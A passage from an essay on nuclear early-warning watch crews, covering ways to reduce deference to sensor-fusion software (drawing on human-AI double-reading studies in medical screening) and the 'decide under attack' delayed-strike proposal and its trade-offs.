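Some of the delay disappears if a different person judges the sensor data. One officer could handle the fused assessment while an analyst who cannot see it monitors the sensor data and reports what they show. The analyst would get plenty of practice, and the officer would get an opinion formed without the fusion software. Staffing one more post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or about five people allowing for leave.

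Breast screening offers two versions of this arrangement. In routine screening, two radiologists typically read each scan independently, and any disagreement leads to a further review. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, the second reader saw marks already made by either a radiologist or an AI system. Four second readers reviewed scans of 220 women and could accept, dismiss or add marks. They knew whether the first marks came from a radiologist or the AI in only half of the cases.

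A warning post would be better off if its analysts read the sensor data before seeing the software's tracks, because an analyst who starts from those tracks may repeat the software's mistakes. Hiding whether software produced some of the tracks is a good idea in exercises. If analysts dismiss fewer false tracks when they know software produced them than when the source is hidden, they are deferring to the software.

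An analyst who makes the same mistakes as the software cannot correct them. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* describes the same limit for eye scans. To avoid learning the software's mistakes, analysts should train on cases that independent experts have classified, not on the software's labels.

If the same five people always read the sensor data, the other officers may stop learning how. The post would then depend on those five, and the others would have no way to judge their advice. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating people who oversee AI agents, mainly to protect their attention. Rotating officers through the analyst's seat would also spread the skill, though each officer would get less practice than a permanent analyst.

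### More time to decide

All these remedies try to make a watch crew more likely to catch a false warning. Falcone and colleagues would instead change what happens when the crew fails to catch one. Their proposal, "decide under attack," is a delayed strike that the president can cancel. They credit the idea to James Winnefeld, a retired admiral and former NORAD commander.

The current option to launch while an attack is on its way dates from 1979 and allows about 30 minutes from warning to launch. The launch sequence takes at least 5 minutes, which leaves about 25 to detect the attack, assess it, reach the president and make a decision. Falcone and colleagues think this hurry is unnecessary. They cite Massachusetts Institute of Technology simulations in which hundreds of land-based missiles would probably survive a first strike.

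With a delayed order, the president would not have to rely on one crew's reading in the first few minutes and could choose which forces to prepare. For example, the president could ready submarines and land-based missiles but keep the bombers on the ground to avoid escalation.

Under this proposal, an enemy could destroy some missiles while the president waited. A greater danger is that the strike would go ahead unless someone cancelled it. An attacker who had faked the warning might then disrupt communications and stop the cancellation from arriving. Falcone and colleagues reply that the delay and alternative communication links would help, since no real missiles would have hit anything. That may be true, but peace would still depend on the cancellation getting through.

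Requiring a second order before the strike would remove this danger, but it would also remove the assurance that the United States would retaliate even if an attack killed the president. Falcone and colleagues rely on that assurance for deterrence, and their article does not resolve this trade-off, which is hard to avoid.

Extra time for the president might also weaken the case for funding officers' practice and sensor displays, if commanders assumed that later evidence would expose any mistake. And some precautions begin before the president decides anything. Bomber crews could still start their engines in response to a false report, so the first few minutes would depend as much as ever on what the officer on watch could see.
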